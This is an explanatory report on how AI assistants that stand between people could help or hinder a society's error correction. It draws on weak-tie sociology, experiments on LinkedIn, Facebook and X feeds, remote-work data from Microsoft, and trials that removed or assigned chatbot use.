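# Can a society still catch its mistakes when AI assistants mediate most human contact?

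## How acquaintances spread news, dissent and corrections

To sociologists, a social network is a set of people and the relationships between them. Job openings, rumours, new farming methods and doubts about the boss's figures often reach people through somebody they know. Who hears what, and how soon, depends a good deal on who is connected to whom. Sociologists had worked out much of how this works by the 1970s.

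AI assistants are general-purpose conversational systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, that answer, write or act for a user. People now ask them things they used to ask each other, and have them summarise a colleague's message, suggest a reply and judge which of the two people is right. If enough human contact went this way, a society might find its mistakes sooner, since everybody would have knowledgeable advice at hand. It might also find them later or never, because people who knew better would not talk to the people who were wrong. No society yet routes most of its contact through assistants, so the overall effect can't be observed directly. There is evidence about parts of the process, from experiments, incidents, formal models and a collapsing question-and-answer website. To judge that evidence, one first has to know what ordinary acquaintances do for each other.

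### Why a close friend's news is often old news

*The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) defined the strength of a relationship as a combination of the time two people spend together, its emotional intensity, how much they confide in each other, and the favours they exchange. A weak tie has little of any of these. Close friends have strong ties, while acquaintances and colleagues in different departments typically have weak ones.

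Suppose Maria is close to both Tom and Priya. She spends a lot of time with each, so Tom and Priya will eventually meet. They will probably get on, because people tend to have ties with others like themselves (homophily), and if both resemble Maria, they likely resemble each other. Granovetter deliberately exaggerated this tendency into a rule that any two people with strong ties to Maria always know each other. Under this rule, if Maria and Tom fall out, news can still pass between them through Priya. So a strong tie is almost never a bridge, meaning a tie that joins two groups that otherwise have little or no contact. Bridges are weak ties, though many weak ties are not bridges.

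That is why close friends often tell each other things they already know. Maria, Tom and Priya hear the same news from the same people. Information that is new to their circle has to come from outside it, usually through an acquaintance. Granovetter illustrated this with a rumour. If everyone tells only close friends, many people hear it two or three times, interest fades a little with each retelling, and the rumour dies out within a few cliques, whereas a rumour passed between acquaintances spreads further.

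Granovetter's best-known evidence comes from interviews with professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. He asked those who had heard of the job through a contact how often they were seeing that contact at the time. Of 54 people, 16.7% saw the contact at least twice a week, 55.6% saw them less often than that but more than once a year, and 27.8% saw them once a year or less. When he asked whether a friend had told them about the job, people repeatedly corrected him, saying it was an acquaintance.

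Those percentages represent nine, thirty and fifteen people, a small sample for supporting a theory, and frequency of contact measures only one of the four components of tie strength. In a footnote, Granovetter acknowledged the objection that most of anybody's ties are weak, so most job news would come through weak ties even if it travelled at random. He had no baseline to test this, but replied that close friends have more reason to help, which one might expect to make up for their smaller numbers.

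Two other results he cites are consistent with this. In a Michigan junior high school with 851 pupils, researchers traced chains of friendship outward from small random samples. Chains through each pupil's first and second choices of friend reached the fewest people, and chains through the seventh and eighth choices reached the most. In another study, white senders had to get a booklet to a Black stranger through personal contacts. The booklet arrived in half the chains where the first white-to-Black handover was to an "acquaintance", compared with 26% where it was to a "friend". None of these studies varied the ties themselves, but a later experiment on LinkedIn, the professional networking site, did.

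The sociologist Ronald Burt argues that ties matter when they cross a gap between people with different information, and that weak ties matter because they are usually the ones that do. He calls such a gap a structural hole, and a person who spans one a broker. In a 2004 study of 673 managers in one firm's supply chain, he had judges rate the managers' ideas for improving the work. Managers who spanned more holes tended to have better-rated ideas, though able managers may also attract wider contacts.

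### Ten people and one lunch

In a hypothetical hospital, a ward has five nurses and the pharmacy has five pharmacists. Everyone within each group knows everyone else well, which makes ten strong ties per group. One nurse, Ana, sometimes has lunch with one pharmacist, Ben, and the two groups have no other contact. The nurses use a printed dosing chart that is wrong because the hospital changed supplier and the new bottles are twice as concentrated. All five pharmacists know this, but none of the nurses do.

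Over lunch Ben mentions the bottles. Ana goes back and tells the other four, and somebody takes the chart down.

If two nurses stop speaking, little changes, since each still hears everything from the other three. But if Ana and Ben stop having lunch together, 25 of the 45 possible pairs among these ten people lose every route to one another, even though only one of the 21 ties is gone. Nobody on the ward would notice the loss, because the nurses still talk and agree with each other as much as ever, though they are all wrong about the dose. Granovetter suspected something similar of Boston's West End, an Italian neighbourhood that never organised against the urban renewal that destroyed it. He argued that a community can consist of separate cliques and still look cohesive to anyone inside one.

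Weak ties, such as those between co-workers who eat lunch together, can spread a false alarm as easily as a true report. Granovetter discusses a textile plant in the American South where workers reported bites from a mysterious insect and so many fell ill that the plant shut. Five of the six women affected earliest appeared socially isolated when researchers asked about friendship, but co-workers often named the six as people they ate with, worked with or shared a car with. Granovetter thought the case inconclusive, though it fits the theory of weak ties.

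### From noticing to acting

Error correction here means the whole process of noticing a mistake, telling others, getting them to listen and check the claim, and then getting the mistake fixed. Different kinds of social ties help at different steps.

Mistakes are easier to notice when acquaintances connect groups that know different things. For example, nurses can study a chart all week and see nothing wrong, because the error shows only when someone compares the chart with what the pharmacists know.

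Someone who can reach the people in error must also be willing to tell them, and dissent can be risky. Granovetter draws on a 1970 study of public health programmes by Becker, which found that central, well-connected figures led the way on safe new programmes but left controversial ones to people at the margins, because the central figures had professional reputations to protect. Granovetter inferred that an unpopular idea will stay within a few cliques and die out unless its early carriers have many weak ties.

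Getting a hearing, by contrast, depends more on strong ties. The other four nurses believe Ana because they know her. Granovetter proposed that people trust a leader when they have a personal contact who can vouch for that leader and, if necessary, intercede. Acting depends on strong ties even more. He cites research on mass communication which found that people rarely act on what the media tell them unless they also hear it from someone they know. A notice about the new bottles might have hung on the ward's board for a month without anyone acting on it. This matching of ties to steps is an inference from separate studies and is only approximate.

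### When one messenger is not enough

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argued that the weak-tie theory holds for only some of the things that spread. A cold or a football score is a simple contagion, which can spread through a single contact. A complex contagion requires contact with two or more separate sources, so repeated reminders from one person are not enough. For example, joining a strike is less risky once others have joined, and a surprising story seems less likely to be one person's invention when several people tell it. They also cite a study in which doctors were reluctant to adopt medical innovations until they saw colleagues using them.

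Suppose a nurse on the ward will set the chart aside only after two people have told her it is wrong. Hearing from Ben is no longer enough for Ana, who now needs to hear from two pharmacists. A second nurse then needs to hear from Ana and one pharmacist. After that, the correction can spread within the ward, since the third nurse hears from two colleagues. The groups now need three ties between them instead of one. Centola and Macy derive the same number for a ring network and give a general formula. If each person needs *a* sources, the bridge needs *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties, so a threshold of three sources requires six ties. They call this number the bridge's width. Ties scattered at random over a large network almost never land close enough together to make a wide bridge. Swapping local ties for distant ones can even stop a complex contagion, because it thins out the local bridges the contagion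 spreads through. *Complex contagions* (2022), a later chapter on the theory, adds that wide bridges typically consist of strong ties, because strong ties cluster.

The result depends on people sticking to their thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds the opposite when adoption is noisy, meaning that people sometimes adopt with less support than they normally want. In that case, creating long ties would speed up the spread more than introducing friends of friends to each other.

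The dispute probably matters less for corrections that are easy to check. Ana can read the label on the bottle, so hearing the correction from Ben alone is enough. The dispute matters more for mistakes of judgement, blame or policy, which she can't check so directly.

### Groups that agree too soon

*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how groups find new solutions. Fully connected groups converge quickly on the same answer, which is fine when the task is easy. Partly connected groups keep enough variety to reach complex innovations that fully connected groups never produce (Derex and Boyd, 2016, cited in the review). The likely reason is that people copy the current best answer when they can all see it, so nobody keeps working on an alternative that would have turned out better. The review also describes simple bots that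 rebroadcast people's guesses to distant parts of a network. The bots helped groups on easy searches, but the advantage disappeared once people could no longer keep track of where it was worth looking. All this research concerns problem-solving, so it applies to news and mistakes only by analogy.

A simple model shows another way for a well-connected group to go wrong. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed it in 1974. Each person holds a belief in the form of a number, say an estimate of next month's rainfall, and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' beliefs:

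*b*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *b*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of attention that person *i* gives to person *j*, and each person's shares add up to one. If everyone hears from everyone else at least indirectly, and gives some weight to their own view, the beliefs settle on a common value. That value is a weighted average of the starting beliefs, and each person's weight in the average is their influence. A person has more influence when influential people give them more attention.

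In 2010 the economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed that, as such a group grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks toward zero. They assumed that each person's initial estimate equals the truth plus an independent error, and that these errors average zero.

Suppose a thousand readers each give half their attention to one columnist and half to their own view, while the columnist gives half to her own view and spreads the rest evenly over the readers. If her share of the total influence is *s*, the readers together have 1 − *s*. Her share comes from half of her own influence and half of theirs, so *s* = ½*s* + ½(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = ½. If her estimate starts 20 millimetres too high and the readers' errors cancel, everybody ends up 10 millimetres too high. Adding a million readers would not change this.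 Even if she is the best forecaster in the country, her error survives because it reaches everyone and nothing averages it out. More recent work puts an AI system in a similar position.

The DeGroot rule describes people pooling guesses by averaging them, so it poorly represents someone who knows the answer. If one person in ten knows the answer is 1, the other nine believe it is 0, and all ten give everyone's view equal weight, the group settles on 0.1. The rule omits the fact that real people can ask the dissenter for a reason.

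### Four ways for an assistant to come between people

*AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as a producer, a mediator and a receiver of information. A finer division helps when describing contact between people, and Ana and Ben will serve as the example.

In substitution, Ana asks an assistant about the dose instead of asking Ben, and if that becomes a habit the lunches may stop. In a relay, Ben writes her a long message and Ana reads an assistant's three-line summary, which may not mention the bottles. With suggested wording, Ben sends the message himself but accepts the assistant's phrasing, and "your chart is wrong" may become something a busy nurse can skim past. With shared verdicts, Ana and Ben disagree, and everyone on the ward asks the same assistant who is right.

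These help or harm at different points. Substitution affects whether anyone ever compares Ana's chart with what Ben knows. Relay and wording affect what Ana is told and how seriously she takes it. With a verdict, the assistant does the checking. Centola and Macy's distinction between exposures and sources applies particularly to verdicts. Five nurses who each got the same answer from one assistant have one source, though it may well feel to them like five.

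There is a good case that assistants improve on all this. Ana knows one pharmacist, who may be on holiday. An assistant's training takes in more pharmacology than Ben will ever read, and it is available at three in the morning. In effect everyone gets a weak tie to nearly every group that has written anything down. Asking also costs less face. Musicians who believe they are improvising with an AI feel released from social judgement and take more risks, even when the partner is really a hidden human, as Youngblood and colleagues report. A nurse too embarrassed to ask a colleague how dilution works may ask an assistant, and catch an error that way. (The same review notes that believing a partner is an AI can also make people conform more, which pulls in the other direction.)

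Machines can also supply information that no acquaintance has. In an experiment the review describes, researchers placed three AI agents in the first generation of a chain of problem-solvers. The agents introduced a counterintuitive strategy that only 1 person in 600 discovered alone, and it persisted through four later, all-human generations. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health consider the information helpful, though that doesn't show it is accurate.

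The ward example shows how this hopeful account could fail. Ben brought up the bottles without Ana asking. Acquaintances volunteer information, whereas an assistant mostly answers questions, and people who do not know they are wrong have no reason to ask. The assistant also needs access to information about the change of supplier, but often only a few people know this kind of local detail until one of them mentions it over lunch.

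### How many people use assistants, and for what

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says it has 1.2 billion weekly users. The true number of people may be lower because the company admits that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can cause double counting, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. A Pew Research Center survey covered in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. AI summaries in search results also reach people who never open a chatbot. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of US adults see them at least sometimes.

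OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. The leading uses are practical guidance, writing and information-seeking, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which covers individual but not company accounts. Outside work, the largest category is "asking", which OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines as seeking information or clarification. People are more than twice as likely to want something produced or done when they are at work as when they are not.

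An earlier breakdown in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* classed 49% of all messages as "asking". It also found that two-thirds of writing requests involved changing text the user had supplied, such as editing, critiquing or translating it. Users presumably send some of that text to other people, so suggested wording is already a common form of mediation.

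Americans use chatbots less for politics than for other purposes. As of October 2026, only 8% of US adults had asked one for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Getting news from chatbots has become somewhat more common since 2025, and 57% of the Americans who ever do it say they run into inaccurate information at least sometimes (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*), though they can report only the errors they notice.

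OpenAI's categories describe what a message asks for but do not show whom the user would otherwise have asked. Asking an AI a question that would have gone to a search engine, or to nobody, does not replace a conversation with an acquaintance.

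## Platform experiments: what changes when software chooses whom people hear from

Social media companies were choosing whom people heard from years before AI assistants existed. Their software suggests new contacts and decides which friends' posts appear first. A company can make these choices differently for randomly chosen users. It can then compare millions of people who differ, on average, only in their contacts or in which of their contacts' posts they see, which Granovetter could not do with his interviews.

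The experiments test whether an intermediary can change who learns what from whom, and whether people then think differently. None of them involves an AI assistant.

### LinkedIn's suggested contacts

LinkedIn shows each member a list of suggested contacts called "People You May Know". An algorithm ranks the list by predicting whether the member will send an invitation, whether the other person will accept, and how much the two will interact afterwards. In 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn tested different versions of this algorithm on randomly chosen members. Some versions led people to add more weak ties, and others fewer. Researchers from LinkedIn, Harvard, Stanford and MIT analysed these trials, which covered over 20 million members, and published the results in *Science* in 2022.

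They measured the strength of a tie in two ways. One was the number of messages two members exchanged once they had connected. The other was the overlap between their contacts:

overlap = *M* / (*D*₁ + *D*₂ − *M* − 2)

Here *M* is the number of contacts the two have in common, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are how many contacts each has. The bottom of the fraction counts everyone either of them knows, except the two themselves. On the hospital ward, any two nurses other than Ana have three colleagues in common and know nobody else, so their overlap is 1. Ana and Ben have no contacts in common, so their overlap is 0.

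The researchers measured what they call job transmissions. They counted one whenever a member joined a company where a contact had started at least a year earlier, if the two had already been connected for a year. This is a rough measure, since the member may have found the job without the contact's help.

LinkedIn could randomise its suggestions but not who accepted them. Ambitious people may accept more suggestions and also change jobs more often, whoever their contacts are. To avoid this bias, the researchers used a two-step method called instrumental variables. They first estimated how many weak and strong ties each version of the algorithm caused people to add, then looked only at how job moves varied with those estimates. Ambition can't distort this comparison because it doesn't affect which version a member gets. The method assumes that the algorithm affected jobs only through the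 new connections. In support of this, the researchers found no change in how much members otherwise posted, commented or sent messages.

The random variation showed that new ties with the fewest messages led to the most job moves. Having more contacts in common made a job move more likely up to about ten, and less likely beyond that. In the raw data, strong ties had looked more useful, because members more often followed a contact into a company when the two had many contacts in common or exchanged many messages.

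The researchers did not record what people told each other, so the reason for this peak is partly guesswork. Suppose an accountant connects with a man who shares none of her contacts. He may hear only about jobs in a field she can't enter, and he has little reason to recommend her. If they share fifty contacts, she has probably already heard about the same openings. Someone who shares a handful of her contacts is more likely to know of a suitable job that she hasn't heard about. In line with this, members who gained weak ties also applied for more jobs. Weak ties produced more applications than strong ties in industries that use a lot of software, but strong ties did better in industries that use little.

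The trials also showed that a recommender can easily reshape a network. The number of mutual connections was one of the algorithm's most important inputs, and engineers could move people toward weaker or stronger ties by changing how the algorithm used this number. A cruder recommender that ranked people only by shared contacts would keep suggesting nurses to nurses, and it would not suggest Ana and Ben to each other if they had never met.

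Two of the five researchers work or have worked for LinkedIn, and the members who saw the suggestions were slightly younger and searched for jobs more actively than the rest. A bigger limit for this report is that passing on job news is pleasant and carries little of the risk of telling an acquaintance she is wrong. The trials are therefore weak evidence about dissent, though they are good evidence about novel information.

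### Facebook's hidden links

Friends often post the same article, perhaps because one got it from the other or because both read the same newspaper. Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion*, distinguished between these explanations by hiding links at random. For seven weeks in 2010, Facebook's software took a small share of the links that users' friends posted and assigned each combination of user and link to one of two groups. The link appeared in the user's feed as usual in the first group but never appeared there in the second, however many friends posted it. Users in the second group could still find the link on the web or receive it in a private message. The experiment covered 253 million users and 76 million links.

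When Facebook hid a link from users' feeds, they still posted it 0.025% of the time. This rate reflects similarity between friends, plus any influence outside the feed. When the link appeared, the rate was 0.191%, about seven times as high, so roughly one in eight of those posts would have happened anyway and the feed caused the rest. The feed also shortened the typical delay after a friend's post from 20 hours to 6. Without the experiment, an observer could easily have thought that users who never saw the link in their feeds had copied their friends.

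The researchers measured tie strength by counting how often two friends had interacted over the previous three months through private messages, comments, photographs that showed both of them, and posts on which both had commented. Users who saw a link from a friend who had left them three comments were 2.83 times as likely to post it as users who saw one from a friend who had left none. When Facebook hid the link, the ratio was 3.84. Close friends had more influence, but they also posted more of what the user would have found anyway. Seeing a link in the feed therefore raised the chance of posting it by a larger factor when the link came from a weak tie.

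Bakshy and colleagues then asked which kind of tie caused more sharing in total. For each kind, they multiplied the effect of a single link by the proportion of displayed links that came from those ties. Suppose, for illustration, that a link from a strong tie causes three times as much sharing as one from a weak tie, but nine links in ten come from weak ties. In ten links, weak ties contribute 9 × 1 = 9 units of sharing and strong ties 1 × 3 = 3, so weak ties account for three-quarters of the total. In the real data, weak ties accounted for a clear majority on all four measures, even though the researchers counted a friend as a strong tie after a single interaction.

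On Facebook, most links came through weak ties because people have so many of them, as the objection in Granovetter's footnote would suggest. But these were also the links people were least likely to come across on their own.

Users could not tell when their feed left out a link. However, the researchers measured only sharing, and did not check whether the links were accurate or whether reading them changed anyone's mind. Sharing a link takes a moment, and most of the influence came from seeing a single friend's post, which makes sharing a simple contagion in Centola and Macy's sense.

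### Different feeds, same opinions

Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election did look at people's opinions. Meta, which owns both platforms, ran them with outside academics, who had the final say over the papers' contents. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics (2023) announced the main results in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*.

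One experiment, reported by Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023), compared the usual ranking with a feed that put the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. Those with the newest-first feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those with the usual ranking. On Facebook, they saw more from moderate friends and 43% less uncivil content. They also saw 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, though such sources normally made up only 2.6% of the feed. After three months, the researchers found no significant difference in how polarised people were on the issues, how they felt about the other party, or how much they knew about politics.

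The figure for untrustworthy sources may not be typical, because Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking during the experiment. Critics later pointed out that these changes temporarily pushed down untrustworthy news after the election, so users with the ordinary feed may have seen less of it than they would have at another time.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, tested a feed without reshares, which are posts passed on from somebody else. Resharing is roughly what Ana did when she told the ward what Ben had told her. Removing reshares cut the proportion of political news in people's feeds by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. Participants also ended up knowing less about the news, probably because more of the reshared material came from reliable outlets than from unreliable ones. Their political attitudes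 did not measurably change. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the drop in news knowledge appeared in the unweighted average for participants, whereas the study's main estimates reweight participants to resemble Facebook's users more broadly. This is limited evidence that a filter against rumours can also stop people hearing true information.

The third experiment comes closest to testing the worry that people hear only from those who agree with them. The median American Facebook user got 50.4% of their content from politically like-minded sources and 14.7% from opposing ones. The researchers cut the like-minded share by about a third for 23,377 users. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes and beliefs, including belief in false claims. As Iyer explains, though,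 most of the replacement content came from sources that were neither like-minded nor opposed, so participants didn't hear much more dissent. Most of the posts also had nothing to do with politics to begin with.

A more recent paper from the same project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), reported a similar result. Cutting content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of it.

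The project's leaders say they do not know why opinions did not change. Three months may have been too short, the platforms may have already shaped opinions over the preceding decade, or people may get enough information elsewhere. The experiments may also have changed too little of the system. Participants' friends still had the ordinary feed and chose what to share from it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* adds that a ranking algorithm can influence what people write, because they learn what gets attention. Changing the feeds of a few thousand readers does not change writers' incentives.

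Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have since found effects. In one from 2023, switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' views on policy and current news to the right over seven weeks, without significantly changing polarisation or party loyalty. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports the researchers' explanation that earlier studies found no effect from switching an algorithm off because first exposure to it may have a lasting effect on behaviour. For example, people who followed new accounts because of the algorithm still follow them after it is switched off.

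In another experiment, during the 2024 campaign, researchers used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans, showing them fewer or more posts with antidemocratic attitudes and hostility toward the other party. Seeing fewer such posts made people feel less negative about the other side, and seeing more had the opposite effect. The shift was comparable to about three years of ordinary change in the US, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. A larger trial that year randomly assigned 9,386 people on three platforms to their usual feeds or one of five alternative rankings for six months. The alternative rankings reduced polarisation by a tiny 0.03 standard deviations.

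Feeds can change people's opinions, but changing whose posts people see often doesn't. These null results are less discouraging for error correction than they look, because feelings about a political party in an election year are among the hardest things to change, and seeing a third fewer posts from allies doesn't give anyone a specific reason to reconsider.

### When a whole company went remote

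In March 2020 Microsoft told its staff to work from home. They could no longer run into each other in a corridor or canteen, so the change tests what happens to ties between groups when people can meet only through software, although no algorithm was choosing their contacts. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang, Teevan and colleagues, 2021) analysed the emails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 US employees.

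The pandemic also changed childcare, stress and much else, so the researchers compared office workers with employees who had already worked from home. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that office workers spent 20% of their collaboration time with other groups beforehand and 12% afterwards, while those already at home went from 20% to 17%. The pandemic's other effects would account for the three points that both lost, and remote work would account for the other five, a quarter of the original level. This holds only if the two sets of employees would have changed in parallel without the switch to remote work, as they had before March.

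*The Future of Information Work*, a later article on the research, reports that remote work cut the share of time people spent with contacts in other business groups by 26%, and the number of groups they were in touch with by 7%. The number of ties that bridged separate parts of the informal network fell by 9%, and the share of time spent on such ties fell by 41%. Employees also added fewer new collaborators and dropped fewer old ones. Yet the total number of people each employee worked with did not significantly change, so anyone who judged the company's health by that number would have missed these changes.

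A reviewer whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2021) pointed out that the office closures also affected the comparison group, because the office-based colleagues of people already working from home went remote. In the published study, Yang and colleagues separated the effect of a person's own move to remote work from the effect of colleagues' moves, and found that colleagues' moves often mattered just as much.

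The same reviewer complained that an early draft had no measure of how well people did their work. That still limits what the study can show about mistakes, because less time with other groups might mean that nobody mentions the new bottles, or it might mean fewer pointless meetings. *Power of Proximity* measures something closer to error correction, the feedback software engineers give on each other's code. Engineers whose teammates all sat in one building got more feedback than those whose teams were spread over several. When the offices closed, that gap shrank by 74%, which suggests that sitting together had caused most of it. But these were close teammates, so the finding is about checking between people with strong ties and doesn't show what happens between departments.

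People may also know whom to ask and still not ask. *Governing relational opportunity in hybrid work*, a 2026 review, describes research in which remote and hybrid employees knew who had the knowledge they needed but lacked the confidence to approach that person. Asking an assistant instead is especially tempting when people lack that confidence.

### How far the comparison with assistants goes

Recommenders and feeds choose which people a user hears from. If LinkedIn's algorithm passed over one acquaintance, it suggested another, who had her own colleagues and news. When Facebook hid a link, the feed still showed other people's posts. An assistant can replace the other person altogether. If ward staff ask an assistant instead of a pharmacist, no pharmacist learns that the ward has been using the wrong chart.

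This doesn't mean that assistants must do more damage than any feed. A Facebook user who missed a link might never have learned what was in it, whereas someone who asks an assistant may get the same news with a better explanation. The sevenfold difference on Facebook is therefore no basis for estimating how much novel information people would lose by asking assistants, or whether they would lose any. Microsoft's 26% is also no basis for predicting how many lunches people would stop having together.

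The experiments show that an intermediary can change people's ties and what reaches them without persuading anyone of anything, and that those affected may have no way to tell. Everyone in the Microsoft case changed at once, so it captures effects that trials on scattered users tend to miss. For example, Ana could avoid assistants and still lose her lunches with Ben if he started asking one instead of going to the canteen. To find out whether assistants displace human contact in this way, researchers have to vary assistant use directly, as one experiment did by having people give up ChatGPT for two weeks.

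## Two weeks without ChatGPT: does asking an assistant replace asking people?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took assistants away from people who used ChatGPT every day. Giving an assistant to people who have never had one would be simpler, but there are fewer and fewer of them left to recruit. New users are also still trying the assistant out, and may not yet have changed whom they ask about anything.

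Giving Ana an assistant would show how her habits change in the first few weeks. Taking it away after two years would show what she does now when she can't use it. Taking it away might understate the assistant's effect, because Ben may have found other company for lunch by then and won't come back for just two weeks. It might also overstate the effect, if Ana has forgotten where to look up a dose and has to ask somebody.

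### How the experiment worked

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. They wanted people who used ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, had used it for at least a month, and would give up AI for $40 a week. Between May and July 2026, 625 people took part. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

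The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. The one-day group served as the comparison, because a single day is too short to change much. Giving both groups the same sort of task made people in the comparison group less likely to drop out or to answer differently because they knew they were the comparison.

A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of common assistants. It also checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, so it could detect ChatGPT messages sent from a phone. Someone who used a different assistant on a phone would have gone undetected unless they admitted it. Participants filled in several longer surveys, and on the other days they briefly reported how many people they had dealt with and how long they had spent socialising and working.

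Zhao and colleagues give their results in standard deviations, which compare a change with how much people differed at the start. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. In-person interactions rose by 0.18, which would move the same person to about the 57th percentile, and social support rose by 0.10.

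In the daily reports, the 14-day group interacted with more people than the one-day group, and the gap widened over the two weeks. The average difference in time spent socialising also grew but was not statistically significant. Working time, mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

These effects are small. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect effects of 0.3 or more, and when a study finds effects well below the size it was designed to detect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large.

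Loneliness fell further among people who had had their ChatGPT accounts for longer, but the time they spent on it each day made no difference. The researchers suggest that an assistant gradually becomes part of a person's routines. If so, trials on new users would miss much of the effect. However, people chose when to sign up, and those who did so early may differ in other ways.

### Recipes and brainstorming

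At the end, the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, and used software to sort the answers by theme. Of the answers, 42.3% described little or no change, 41.5% described an improvement, and 8.8% described something worse or mixed. In 7.7%, or about 20 people if everyone who finished the study answered, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. For example, they asked family members for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues.

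This is the study's most direct evidence of substitution, but 7.7% could be too low. The question was about people's social lives, not where they went for answers, so someone who asked a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet might not have thought to mention it. However, other explanations were just as common. In 9.2% of answers, people said they had more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices, and in 8.5% they said they felt more present in conversation. Some of the extra contact may therefore have come from spending less time at a screen, which might also happen if people gave up a video game.

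### Reasons for doubt

People in the 14-day group earned an $80 bonus if they stayed off AI, and those in the one-day group earned $5.71. Anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week wasn't in the study, so the results may not hold for the people who depend on assistants most. Others may have signed up because they already wanted to use AI less, and were inclined to notice an improvement.

Participants also reported on their own social lives, knowing how long they had gone without AI. After two weeks without it, they may have felt they should have seen more of their friends and answered accordingly. But they reported no significant improvement in mood or general well-being, which they probably would have done if they had only been trying to make themselves look good.

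About 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the last survey. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the answers to account for this and got similar estimates, although reweighting can correct only for differences they had recorded. About a fifth of those who finished in the 14-day group had broken the rules at least once, so the effect of complete abstention may be somewhat larger than reported. A grant from OpenAI helped pay the participants, but the company had no part in the design or analysis, and the result is not favorable to it.

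In two weeks, a participant can ask a sister for a recipe but probably can't get to know someone new in another department. Participants' friends and colleagues also still had their own assistants, whereas in the Microsoft study everyone switched to remote work at once.

A follow-up survey two weeks later is harder to interpret. Among the 442 people who replied, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. They said they were using AI less, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. If assistants crowd out contact, the benefit should fade once people go back to them. Perhaps the group had picked up lasting social habits, or perhaps two weeks of abstaining had changed their view of their lives more than their behavior.

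### Trials that gave people a chatbot

Other researchers have assigned people to use chatbots, and their results seem to conflict. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the comparison groups did.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants. Those assigned to talk to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

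The plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), set out two hypotheses without committing to either. AI might help people cope and so strengthen their relationships, or it might replace those relationships. The researchers calculated that 8,000 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, so a statistically significant effect in a trial this large can still be small.

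The direction matches Zhao and colleagues' finding, since adding AI reduced contact and removing it increased contact. But the French participants were talking about their feelings and worries, which is a small part of what people use ChatGPT for. Fréget told Osmonbekov that such conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out or call somebody. That is a different process from asking for a recipe. A control group that wrote about its worries in a daily diary would have helped separate the effect of the AI from that of dwelling on one's problems.

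*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They divided people among nine conditions, which combined text or one of two voices with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Over the four weeks, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because no group went without a chatbot. So although the trial can compare the effects of voice and text, it can't show whether people would have seen more of their friends without a chatbot.

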